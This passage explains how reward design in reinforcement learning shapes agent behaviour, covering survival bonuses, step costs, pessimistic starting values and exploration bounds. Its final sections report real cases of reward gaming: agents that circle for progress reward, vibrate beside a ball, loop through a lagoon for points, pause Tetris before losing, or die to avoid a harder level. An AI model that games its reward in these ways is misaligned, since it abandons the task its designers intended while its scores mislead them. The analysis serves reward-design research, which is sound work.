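A well-known example from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows the whole range on a single map. The grid has four columns and three rows, with one blocked square in the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. There is no discounting. The textbook chapter, *Making Complex Decisions*, describes how the best policy changes with the reward for each ordinary square:

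| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round where the short route passes the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of falling into the −1, however long that takes |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

The list leaves out some ranges, and the chapter notes that there are other optimal policies between these.

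The strangest behaviour is in the fourth row, where an agent between the −1 and the blocked square repeatedly walks into the blocked square. Four times in five it stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down to safety. This takes five steps on average and lowers the return by at most about 0.11. If it tried to move up instead, it would land in the −1 about one time in nine. Gao (2021) works through the same grid in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* and points out that the policy at −0.04 is cautious but still carries some of this risk. She says that better conditions generally make the policy more conservative.

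In the last row, any positive reward per step keeps the agent from either exit, because an undiscounted bonus adds up without limit. With γ = 0.99, staying on the grid forever would be worth only 100 times the reward per step, so a bonus below 0.01 would make the +1 worth more than staying. The Tiered Reward rule would allow only rewards per step between −0.01 and 0.01. This excludes the textbook's −0.04, although on a map this small −0.04 still leads the agent to the +1 exit when there is no discounting.

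A designer can find such thresholds without solving the problem again for every possible reward. An exercise in the online edition of *Making Complex Decisions* hints that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward per step. Each policy's line depends on only two numbers, its expected lifetime in steps and its expected reward from everything else, both discounted if γ is below 1. The expected lifetime is the slope of the line, and the best policy for a given reward per step is the one whose line is highest there. As the reward per step rises, a steeper line is the only kind that can overtake the highest one, so the best policy's expected lifetime never gets shorter.

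In the cliff example with a walk of 100 steps, jumping is worth −100 for any reward per step r, walking is worth 63.4r + 11, and hiding is worth 100r. Walking and jumping are worth the same at r = −1.75, and walking and hiding are worth the same at r = 0.3. These are the two limits found earlier.

### Survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 in a walking task

These calculations describe the best policy for a known problem. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested how changing the bonus affects what an agent learns. They trained a simulated two-legged character, Walker2D, with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses neural networks. The character earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. It also received a survival bonus on every step until it fell. They compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, with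 ten training runs per experiment, and tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable.

The default survival bonus of 1 did far better than a bonus of 0 or 5. Without a bonus, the character had too much trouble finding a basic walk and ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step.

A larger bonus can make standing still the best policy if walking is risky. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that walking earns 2 per step with a 1 per cent risk of a fall each time, and that a fall has no penalty of its own. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, a fall loses the agent 100 in future bonuses, or 1 per step on average, so walking is worthwhile. A bonus of 5 raises the average loss to 5 per step, so standing still is better.

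Reda and colleagues instead explain both failures as local minima, meaning that the learner got stuck on a policy worse than the best available. A character that walks without falling collects the bonus too, which supports their view. But the test scores exclude the bonus, so they don't show whether a good walk would also have earned more under the training reward. Reda and colleagues also caution that the benchmarks were fairly simple and that other algorithms might respond differently.

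Another of their experiments suggests that the learner matters too. Training was more likely to get stuck on standing still when the policy chose target joint angles instead of forces. One constant set of angles can hold a standing posture, so the agent learns to earn the bonus this way very early. To avoid this, they first trained the agent from more varied starting postures, then returned to the usual start once it had learned a basic walk.

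Survival bonuses are still in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid movement, gives a constant positive reward at each step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. Otherwise, penalties for effort and awkward movement can add up to a step cost that makes it worthwhile to fall and end the episode early.

Designers also treat the fatal step in different ways. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a penalty of 1 on the last step in one task, a reward of zero in a second and, in a third, a healthy bonus of 1 on every step, including the last. In that third task, the death penalty is slightly negative before other penalties are subtracted, but at γ = 0.99 dying still loses the agent about 99 in discounted future bonuses. *HuMBLE* and *SafeExplorer* show that the practice has lasted, but neither tests how large the bonus should be, so they don't confirm the result from 2020.

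### When a learned reward is always positive or always negative

A reward can contain a survival bonus or a step cost that nobody chose. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. One common version trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. If q is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, a common choice of reward is −log(1 − q), which is never negative and so acts as a survival bonus. Another is log q, which is never positive and so acts as a step cost. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that the sign alone can determine whether the agent prolongs the episode or ends it, however well the classifier works.

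The smallest example from Kostrikov and colleagues has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can also go back from the second state to the first, but that step earns roughly zero because the expert never takes it. Under the positive reward, they put the first step at about 0.3 and the step to the goal at about 0.477. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the expert's path, about 1.06 for going back once before finishing, and about 15 for circling forever. The direct path would beat a single detour only if the first step earned less than about 0.01.

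The positive reward can also make a classifier look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always gave 0.5, which turned the reward into a constant survival bonus. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

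The same bias made a simulated robot arm fail completely at a task it was supposed to finish. Trained with the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm had to reach for a block or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. An always-negative reward instead makes agents give up early in tasks where they need to survive. A third version can take either sign, but its values are mostly negative early in training because an untrained agent's steps are easy to tell from the expert's. Agents trained with it commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

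All of these versions assigned a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. Zero is neutral only if ordinary steps can be worth more or less than zero, depending on how well the agent does. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore had the classifier also learn a reward for the state after the ending, so that ending an episode the way the expert does could earn more than continuing. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

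Later papers handle this bias in different ways. *LS-IQ* (2023) also warns that setting the value after the ending to zero can bias an agent towards surviving or towards stopping. It calculates the final state's value directly, as that state's reward divided by 1 − γ. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar calculation and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the same problem for ordinary rewards and deliberately sets the value after an ending too low. That suits endings that are failures, but applying it to food that ends the episode would give the agent another reason to hide.

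*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robot manipulation agents that stay alive to collect positive rewards and never complete the task. The remedy is to subtract the maximum possible reward from the reward at every step, so that all rewards are negative. This works when success is the only way to end the episode. If dropping the object also ended the episode, it could become the quickest way to stop losing reward.

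Rewards learned from people's preferences can have the same bias. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the highest total reward on any loop, meaning any sequence of steps that begins and ends in the same state. If that total is positive and there is no discounting, an agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop forever. A hypothesis based on this total and on whether the best policy should end the episode was highly predictive of differences in performance across 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. A designer can apply the same check to a hand-written reward. In the foraging problem, the shortest loop is a single step in the shelter, which gives a reward of b.

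## Why a Q-learner can settle on hiding when foraging would pay more

A Q-learner may never learn that foraging is the best policy, even when the reward makes it so. The simplest case has no survival bonus (b = 0). The effective penalty for death is then 100, and foraging is better than hiding if the food reward F is above 11.1. With F = 30, an agent that forages on every step has an expected return of about 156, while an agent that hides forever gets 0.

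### One early death

Suppose both Q-values start at zero and the agent dies on its first trip. With α = 0.1, the Q-value for foraging falls to −10, as in the card game earlier. Staying pays nothing and leads back to the shelter, so its Q-value remains at exactly zero however often the agent stays. Three safe trips would put foraging ahead again:

| After | Q-value for foraging | Q-value for staying |
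|---|---|---|
| The fatal first trip | −10 | 0 |
| One safe trip | −6 | 0 |
| Two safe trips | −2.4 | 0 |
| Three safe trips | 0.84 | 0 |

A greedy learner never makes those trips, so it stays in the shelter for good. A death on the second, third or fourth trip has the same effect. Early in training, each safe trip adds about 3 to the Q-value for foraging. A death cuts that value by a tenth and then subtracts 10, so the value stays above zero only if it was more than 11.1 before the death, which takes four safe trips. The probability of dying on one of the first four trips is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. At least that share of greedy learners end up in the shelter for good, and later deaths add some more.

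With ε = 0.1, the agent goes out at random on one step in twenty. Three more trips then take about 60 steps on average, and all three are safe 73 per cent of the time, so random exploration usually corrects the low estimate of foraging quickly. The convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action, which the ε-greedy learner does but the greedy learner does not once it stops foraging.

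### Food that is several steps away

Suppose the food is five steps from the shelter, and at each step the agent can go on or turn back to the shelter. If turning back has the higher Q-value at every step, reaching the food takes five exploratory steps in a row. Each has a probability of 0.05, so the chance of all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The agent would need more than 3 million steps on average to reach the food once, or over 6,000 episodes of 500 steps. An untrained agent with every Q-value at zero would reach it on one attempt in 32.

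In an endless run, the ε-greedy learner would still try every action infinitely often, so it meets the theorem's conditions. But it may go thousands of episodes between meals, and few designers can wait that long.

A single death next to the food would not create this situation, because a Q-learning update changes only the entry for the last step before the death. The four earlier steps would still have the same value as turning back, so the agent would keep wandering out to the place where it died. For turning back to have the higher value at every step of the route, the agent must have died at each one, or something such as a survival bonus must have raised the value of turning back.

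### When zero is a pessimistic starting value

With the bonus back at b = 1, foraging is still the best policy at F = 30. Suppose the agent's first action is to stay. It receives a reward of 1, and the Q-value for staying rises from zero to 0.1. The Q-value for foraging, which it has never tried, is still zero. A greedy learner therefore stays again, which raises the value of staying further, and it never forages.

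This agent hides without ever having died. If greedy learners break ties at random, half of them choose to stay on their first move and then hide forever. Of the other half, 34 per cent die on one of their first four trips, as before, and then hide too. In total, at least 67 per cent of greedy learners end up hiding under a reward that favours foraging.

Zero is a pessimistic starting value here because the true Q-values of both actions are about 164. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, work out where pessimism begins. If every ordinary step pays r and every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first update changes an entry to

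Q₀ + α(1−γ)[r/(1−γ) − Q₀]

The dividing line is r/(1−γ), the value of collecting r forever. Below that line, an entry rises the first time the agent tries the action, so familiar actions look better than untried ones. Above it, the entry falls and untried actions look better. With Q-values that start at zero and γ = 0.99, the sign of the reward per step decides which of these happens:

| Reward per step | r/(1−γ) | Entry after the first try | Early behaviour |
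|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 0.1 | Repeats what it has tried |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Moves at random |
| −1 | −100 | −0.1 | Tries what it hasn't tried |

Matignon and colleagues call the behaviour in the first row "moving round in circles". They tested different starting values on a simulated mouse searching a 20 × 20 maze for cheese, but they report no results for values below the dividing line because the mouse took too long to find the cheese. They also tested a pendulum that had to swing itself upright. Its reward was the height of its tip, which is negative in the lower half of the swing and positive in the upper half. With zero starting values, the learner explored systematically in the lower half but went round in circles in the upper half, which contains the goal.

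Random exploration also takes longer to get an agent out of hiding when the agent receives a bonus. While the agent hides, its Q-value for staying climbs towards 100. Once it reaches 100, a safe trip has a target of 31 + 99 = 130, and it takes 14 safe trips in a row to raise the Q-value for foraging from zero to above 100. The chance of that is only 23 per cent, and a death along the way can undo the gains of several trips. Without the bonus, three safe trips were enough for foraging to overtake staying, even from a Q-value of −10. A later section covers one remedy, higher starting values.

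### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) describe this trap in people and organisations and call it the hot stove effect. Someone who touches a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves won't learn that most are cold. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates an option avoids it and so gets no evidence to correct the estimate. Denrell and March argue that this asymmetry biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk.

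They also find that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor. Random exploration is one kind of imprecision that helps. But slower learning doesn't help a greedy forager whose Q-values start at zero. With α = 0.01, a fatal first trip lowers the Q-value for foraging to −1 instead of −10, but −1 is still below zero. Dying on any of the first four trips still traps the agent.

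Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias can arise even when a bad first impression only makes a learner try an option less, rather than avoid it completely. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its samples has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7 per cent of the time.

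The learner in this example handles its data correctly, but bad early payoffs keep more of their weight than good ones because fewer new payoffs follow them. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new payoff brings the expected average up only to −2/3.

Denrell proves a similar result for a learner that updates its estimate with a constant step size, as many Q-learners do. Let z be its estimate after the first few payoffs, and n the number of further payoffs it samples, which depends on z. Each update multiplies the weight of the old estimate by 1 − α, so z ends up with a weight of w = (1−α)ⁿ. The new payoffs, which average the true value u, share the remaining weight. For a given z, the expected final estimate is therefore wz + (1−w)u. If z is correct on average, taking the average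 over all values of z gives

expected final estimate = u + Cov(z, w)

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be low while the other is high. A learner that samples more after a good impression has a low w when z is high, so its final estimate is too low on average.

With b = 0, a foraging trip earns an average reward of 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17, ignoring everything that follows it. Suppose an agent starts with the correct estimate of 17 and makes one trip. If it survives, its estimate rises to 18.3 and it makes ten more trips, after which its expected estimate is about 17.5. If it dies, its estimate falls to 5.3 and it makes only one more trip, after which its expected estimate is about 6.5. The average over all agents is 16.4, which is close to 17, but the one agent in ten that died on its first trip has an estimate far below 17.

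The theorem doesn't fit a Q-learner exactly. It assumes that the starting estimate is correct on average, which a starting value of zero usually isn't. It also assumes that payoffs don't depend on the learner's own estimates, but a Q-learning target includes the highest Q-value in the next state. The theorem is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

More careful statistics would not remove the problem entirely. Denrell also considers learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and account for sample size. Their estimates are right on average, but with normally distributed payoffs and prior beliefs, most of these learners still underestimate the option if they sample it more when early payoffs are good.

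The evidence from people is mixed. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the simplest version, with a single risky option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They did find a related effect in an experiment where 101 people played beekeepers, who could harvest honey from a hive or avoid it and had to learn from the bees' appearance which hives were dangerous. Participants who got no feedback on the hives they avoided later chose correctly on 71.5 per cent of test trials, compared with 81.5 per cent for those who always saw what a hive would have yielded.

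In a simulation of the same kind of task, Rich and Gureckis compared a learner that got feedback only when it approached an option with one that got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials. The second learner developed no lasting bias, so the first learner's bias came from the link between choice and feedback. A Q-learner has the same link because it updates only the value of the action it takes.

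### Bees that avoid unreliable flowers

*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) studied the effect in simulated bumblebees. Each bee had a small neural network that learned from the nectar the bee found. Over 500 generations, a genetic algorithm selected the bees that collected the most nectar, so the learning rules themselves evolved.

The researchers then offered 200 of these bees two kinds of flower that held the same amount of nectar on average. One kind always held 0.5 microlitres. The other held 1 microlitre half the time and was otherwise empty. The bees clearly preferred the reliable flowers.

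The evolved learning rates were around 0.8. At that rate, one empty flower cuts an estimate of 1 to 0.2, well below the 0.5 that the reliable flowers provide. The bee then visits the reliable flowers, so its low estimate of the unreliable ones doesn't change. An occasional exploratory visit may find nectar and restore the preference for the unreliable flowers, but only until the next empty one. Niv and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how estimates turn into choices, a bee makes fewer than half its visits to the unreliable flowers at any learning rate above zero. The share falls as the learning rate rises.

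The simulated bees were cautious even though they were not built to value each extra drop of nectar less than the one before. Such diminishing value is a common explanation for this kind of caution in animals. Bees that evolved with only reliable flowers behaved the same way when they met unreliable ones, so the caution did not depend on risk during their evolution either.

The bees lose nothing by avoiding a flower that is no better on average, so this result alone doesn't show that a learner will give up a better option. But the two Q-values in the foraging problem are also almost equal. With b = 0, staying for one step and then foraging is worth 0.99 × 156, or about 154, which is only 1.6 less than foraging at once.

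If a learner has found these correct values and then dies on a trip, its Q-value for foraging drops from 156 to about 130 with α = 0.1. A greedy learner then stays in the shelter for about 170 steps, until the Q-value for staying, which shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step, falls below the one for foraging. Here the fixed step size violates the convergence theorem's condition on step sizes. If the step size shrank as the theorem requires, a death late in training would hardly change the table.

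### Finding the goal for the first time

When rewards are sparse, the agent may have no success to learn from. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) examined how many steps a learner needs in a deterministic world. Earlier work had concluded that this number could grow exponentially with the size of the world unless the learning method had extra features. Koenig and Simmons showed that a simple change to the reward or the starting values was enough to avoid this.

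The reward can be changed from a goal reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, to an action penalty, which is −1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the effect when Q-values start at zero. Learning with a goal reward can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states (|S|), but with an action penalty, on the order of |A||S|² steps are enough, where |A| is the number of actions.

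The exponential growth can be seen in a corridor where one action moves the agent a step closer to the food and the other sends it back to the shelter. With a goal reward, every Q-value stays at zero until the first success, so the agent moves at random. It needs 62 steps on average to reach food five steps away, and about 2.1 million to reach food 20 steps away. With an action penalty, trying an action for the first time lowers its Q-value, so the agent picks the other action the next time it is in the same place. A corridor with food 20 steps away has 21 states, so |A||S|² is only 882, although the bound may be some constant multiple of that.

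In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons give the limit as order n³ for n states. This is consistent because each state can have up to about n actions. They also prove that no method that starts without knowing what its actions do has a lower order of growth in the worst case. Learning a map along the way can still save many steps in some worlds. Their later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), extends the analysis to a second learning method and shows how the limits depend on the structure of the world.

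The proof in *Exploration with and without a Map* assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out death. In the foraging problem, any step cost makes a greedy agent leave the shelter for the first time, but it may not be enough to make the agent leave again after a fatal trip. One death lowers the Q-value for foraging to −10. With a step cost of 0.05, the Q-value for staying never falls below −5, so the agent stays in the shelter. With a cost of 1, the Q-value for staying falls below −10 after about 105 steps and the agent tries foraging again, but that cost also cancels the whole death penalty.

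The exponential case satisfies every condition of the convergence theorem. An agent that moves at random will reach the food infinitely often in an endless run, but the first visit may come long after the designer has stopped training.

### Same best policy, different learning speed

Sowerby and colleagues studied how the choice of reward affects Q-learning's speed. On the textbook grid with the +1 and −1 exits, they generated about 10 million random reward functions and found about 5,000 whose best policy was the one they wanted. Q-learning learned the right actions at very different speeds across those 5,000.

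They then compared rewards on a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, the goal is at the right end, and the two actions move one step left or right. The discount factor is 0.95. For each reward they give the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best:

| Reward | At the goal | Elsewhere | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
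| Action penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| Both combined | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

The figures are for an agent at the left end, 59 steps from the goal. From there, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. Wasting one step loses 5 per cent of that, or 0.0024. With an action penalty, a wasted step adds one more −1 at the end of the walk, which lowers the discounted return by 0.0485. The combined reward has both effects, so the gap in value between the right and wrong actions is their sum. The smaller the gap, the smaller the error in the Q-values that can make the wrong action look better.

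The agent learned at similar speeds with the action penalty and the combined reward, and faster with either than with the goal reward. It isn't clear how much of this came from the larger gaps, because both rewards also make zero an optimistic starting value, which improves exploration. The chain is also an easy case, since an agent moving at random reaches the end in roughly 3,500 steps on average. The experiment confirms that step penalties can speed up learning, but it doesn't show exponential growth.

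The researchers also added 19 subgoals to the combined reward, one every three states. When each subgoal gave a reward of −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all. When the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, it learned faster.

With equal subgoals, an agent loses less per step by stepping back and forth over one subgoal than by walking on. Walking on loses 1, 1 and 0.7 in turn, an average of 0.9 per step, while stepping back and forth loses 1 and 0.7 in turn, an average of 0.85. Walking on is better only because it eventually reaches the goal, and near the start of the chain its advantage is tiny.

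Sowerby and colleagues measure the smallest discount factor at which a reward still produces the right policy. It was about 0.95 with equal subgoals, which is right at the limit for this chain. It was 0.92 with no subgoals and about 0.82 with rising ones. Adding a reward to every state did not guarantee fast learning either. One such reward, with an action gap close to zero, did much worse than a carefully designed one.

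### A run that never saw its goal

Late discovery is also a problem on real machines. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a neural-network version of Q-learning to swing up a pole attached to a motor-driven cart and keep it balanced. In one experiment, the agent received a penalty of 0.01 for each step unless the pole was nearly upright and the cart was near the middle of its track. Hitting the end of the track brought a penalty of 1 and ended the episode.

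Four of the five training runs made little progress until they happened to reach the goal area, at around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210, and then improved quickly. The fifth run never reached it in 300 episodes and did not learn to swing up the pole. In a separate experiment, the cost fell gradually as the pole rose, and all five runs found a good policy within 120 episodes.

Since four runs learned the task under the same costs, the reward can't explain why the fifth failed. Lange and colleagues also added a single recorded success to the starting data of two further runs, and both learned about as quickly as with the gradual cost. There were few runs, but the results suggest that the main obstacle is finding the goal for the first time.

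The step penalty did not prevent the failure, even though Koenig and Simmons found that such penalties make exploration efficient. Their analysis applies to a table, where trying one action doesn't change the entries for untried actions. When a neural network learns that familiar actions are penalized, its estimates for similar untried actions usually change too, so the agent probably has much less reason to try them. The convergence theorem also assumes a look-up table, so it doesn't cover this learner.

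### Cliff walking and SARSA

SARSA is a closely related method. Where Q-learning's target has the highest Q-value in the next state, SARSA's has the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next, a′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

SARSA is named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Because the next action, a′, is sometimes random, the agent's exploratory mistakes lower SARSA's estimates.

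The standard illustration is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Falling off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route, along the cliff's edge, takes 13 steps, and the route along the top row takes 17.

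With ε = 0.1 and four actions, an agent on the edge has a 0.025 probability of randomly stepping off on each move. It passes ten squares above the cliff, so it falls on more than one crossing in five. Q-learning still learns the route along the edge, which is best for an agent that makes no random moves. SARSA learns a route further from the cliff and earns more reward during training.

Lange and colleagues saw a similar contrast with their pole. When 5 per cent of actions were random, the pole regularly fell during 20-second training episodes, even with policies that could balance it for several minutes without random actions.

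In the foraging problem with two actions, SARSA and Q-learning learn to hide under the same conditions. At the threshold, staying and foraging have the same value, so choosing between them at random doesn't lower the expected return. The two methods can learn different policies when the path to the food is dangerous only for an agent that makes random moves. Suppose there is no survival bonus and the shelter opens onto a ledge, with food worth 30 ten steps along it. Reaching the food ends the episode. Walking straight ahead is safe, but at each step on the ledge the agent has a 0.05 chance of stepping off at random and dying.

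Q-learning assigns setting out a value of about 27, so it learns to go. SARSA assigns about −22 to setting out and −18 to staying, so it learns to hide, even though the walk is safe for an agent that has stopped exploring. Staying has a negative value because random actions will eventually take the agent onto the ledge anyway. Learning to hide doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which applies only to Q-learning. Hiding is the better policy for an agent that will always act at random on one step in ten. If ε falls gradually to zero while the agent keeps trying every action, SARSA can also learn to make the trip.

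## Recorded cases of rewards that led agents away from the task

In most of the best-known cases of misdirected rewards, the agent found a small reward that it could collect repeatedly and had little reason to finish the task. A few agents avoided a loss by stopping play, which is closer to hiding in a shelter.

### Progress that pays more than once

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA in which each update also adjusts the values of recently visited state-action pairs. In their first experiments with the goal, they rewarded the agent for driving towards it and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward during the roughly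 half of each circle when it was heading towards the goal and receiving no penalty during the rest.

Klassen (2016) quotes this account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reduces it to a problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 to the reward for every step toward the goal raises an ordinary step forward to +2 but leaves a step back at −1, so each round trip gains 1. With no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects unlimited reward, so it should never go to the goal.

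Discounting can reverse that result. At γ = 0.99, pacing in Klassen's example is worth roughly 50 and going to the goal about 103. Pacing is worth more only when γ is above about 0.995. So circling can earn reward without being the best policy, and the agent may circle anyway because it found the loop before the goal.

The same mistake is easy to make in the foraging problem. Suppose the food is worth 30, ends the episode and lies ten safe steps from the shelter, and there is no survival bonus. To help the agent find it, the designer adds +2 for each step towards the food and 0 for each step back. An agent that takes one step out and one step back, forever, has a return of

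2 + 2γ² + 2γ⁴ + … = 2/(1−γ²)

which is about 100.5 at γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the food is worth only 46.5, and 19.1 of that comes from the progress reward.

| γ | Pacing forever | Walking to the food |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| 0.95 | 20.5 | 35.0 |
| 0.99 | 100.5 | 46.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000.5 | 49.6 |

Pacing becomes the better policy at a γ of about 0.97. At γ = 0.99, food would have to be worth more than about 97.5 to make the agent eat. Alternatively, the designer could keep the food at 30 and cut the progress reward to 0.6. These limits are the same however far away the food is, because an agent standing right next to it faces the same choice between eating once and pacing forever. (Charging the agent for steps back, in the way the next section describes, removes the profit altogether.)

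A pacing agent receives an average reward of 1 per step, the same as the default survival bonus. Although it moves around outdoors, eating would end its steady reward, just as it would for an agent that stays in the shelter. A Q-learner is also likely to discover this reward before the food, because the first step out of the shelter immediately gives 2 and the food is ten steps away. Finding the food later would not change the best policy.

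### The soccer robot and the boat race

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts a similar case, in which a robot was supposed to learn soccer. Because possession matters in soccer, the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The anecdote is second-hand and includes no scores or training details, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. Ng and colleagues attribute several such "bugs" to added rewards that lacked one mathematical property.

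Unlike the rewards for the bicycle and the soccer robot, which were added as guidance, the misleading reward in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) was the game's own score. Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

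The reinforcement learning agent found a lagoon away from the course where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have thought it was better at racing than people are.

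OpenAI observed this behaviour in its own training, so this case is stronger evidence than the soccer story. However, OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm or say how many runs it did, so the case shows that the failure can happen but not how reliably it does. Circling earned more than completing the course normally, so better exploration of the course would not obviously have fixed the problem. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warns that inferring the reward from other games could teach the wrong lesson, for example that driving off the road matters little because most racing games barely penalise it.

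### Pausing a lost game

The closest match to hiding comes from a program that didn't use reinforcement learning. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays old Nintendo games. The software uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tend to go up, then searches for button presses that increase them. In Tetris, the player loses when the stacked blocks reach the top. The software played badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused.

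Pausing the game is like staying in the shelter in the foraging problem, because the agent neither gains nor loses anything. With no survival bonus, a death penalty of 100 and repeatable food worth 30, a trip is worth making only while the risk of death is below 30/130, or about 23 per cent. If the risk permanently rises above that level, the agent should forage until then and hide afterwards. When the next block will end a game of Tetris, the risk is 100 per cent, so no reward for placing the block could make up for the loss.

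Murphy's program looked ahead by simulating the game, so an unlucky first experience can't explain why it paused. Under its objective, a paused game scored higher than a lost one. The objective didn't necessarily favour pausing from the start, since a better player would have kept clearing lines and earning points, and would have reached the hopeless position much later or not at all. This was a demonstration of one program, not a controlled test, but the mechanism is simple enough that a designer can check for it in advance by looking for any action that freezes the game without a penalty.

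### Dying to avoid the next level

An agent can also avoid a future loss by ending the game. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human overseer block the dangerous actions of agents learning Atari games. In one game, Road Runner, the player should collect points and get through the levels. A deep reinforcement learning agent, one whose policy or value estimates come from a neural network, killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing on the second.

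This observation from training doesn't establish the cause. The score may have made an early death the better choice, as a high step cost can. The second level could also have offered plenty of points to a competent player, but the agent never learned to play it well because it kept dying before reaching it. That would be another case of the hot stove effect, applied to a whole level. Starting some training episodes on the second level would help separate the two explanations. If the agent learned to score well there and still chose to die on the first level, the reward would be the more likely cause.

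### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function, and some of the resulting rewards repeat the mistake from the bicycle experiment. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards as short Python functions for nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks. They trained the agents with PPO, a neural-network method that adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions from Q-values. In the DoorKey-8×8 grid world, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and without shaping it receives no reward until it reaches the goal.

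One of the generated reward functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5 per cent of the time. At the study's discount factor of γ = 0.99, collecting 0.02 on every step forever is worth 2, or about 1.3 if every third action is a turn. Reaching the goal in this family of grid worlds gives a reward of at most 1 and ends the episode.

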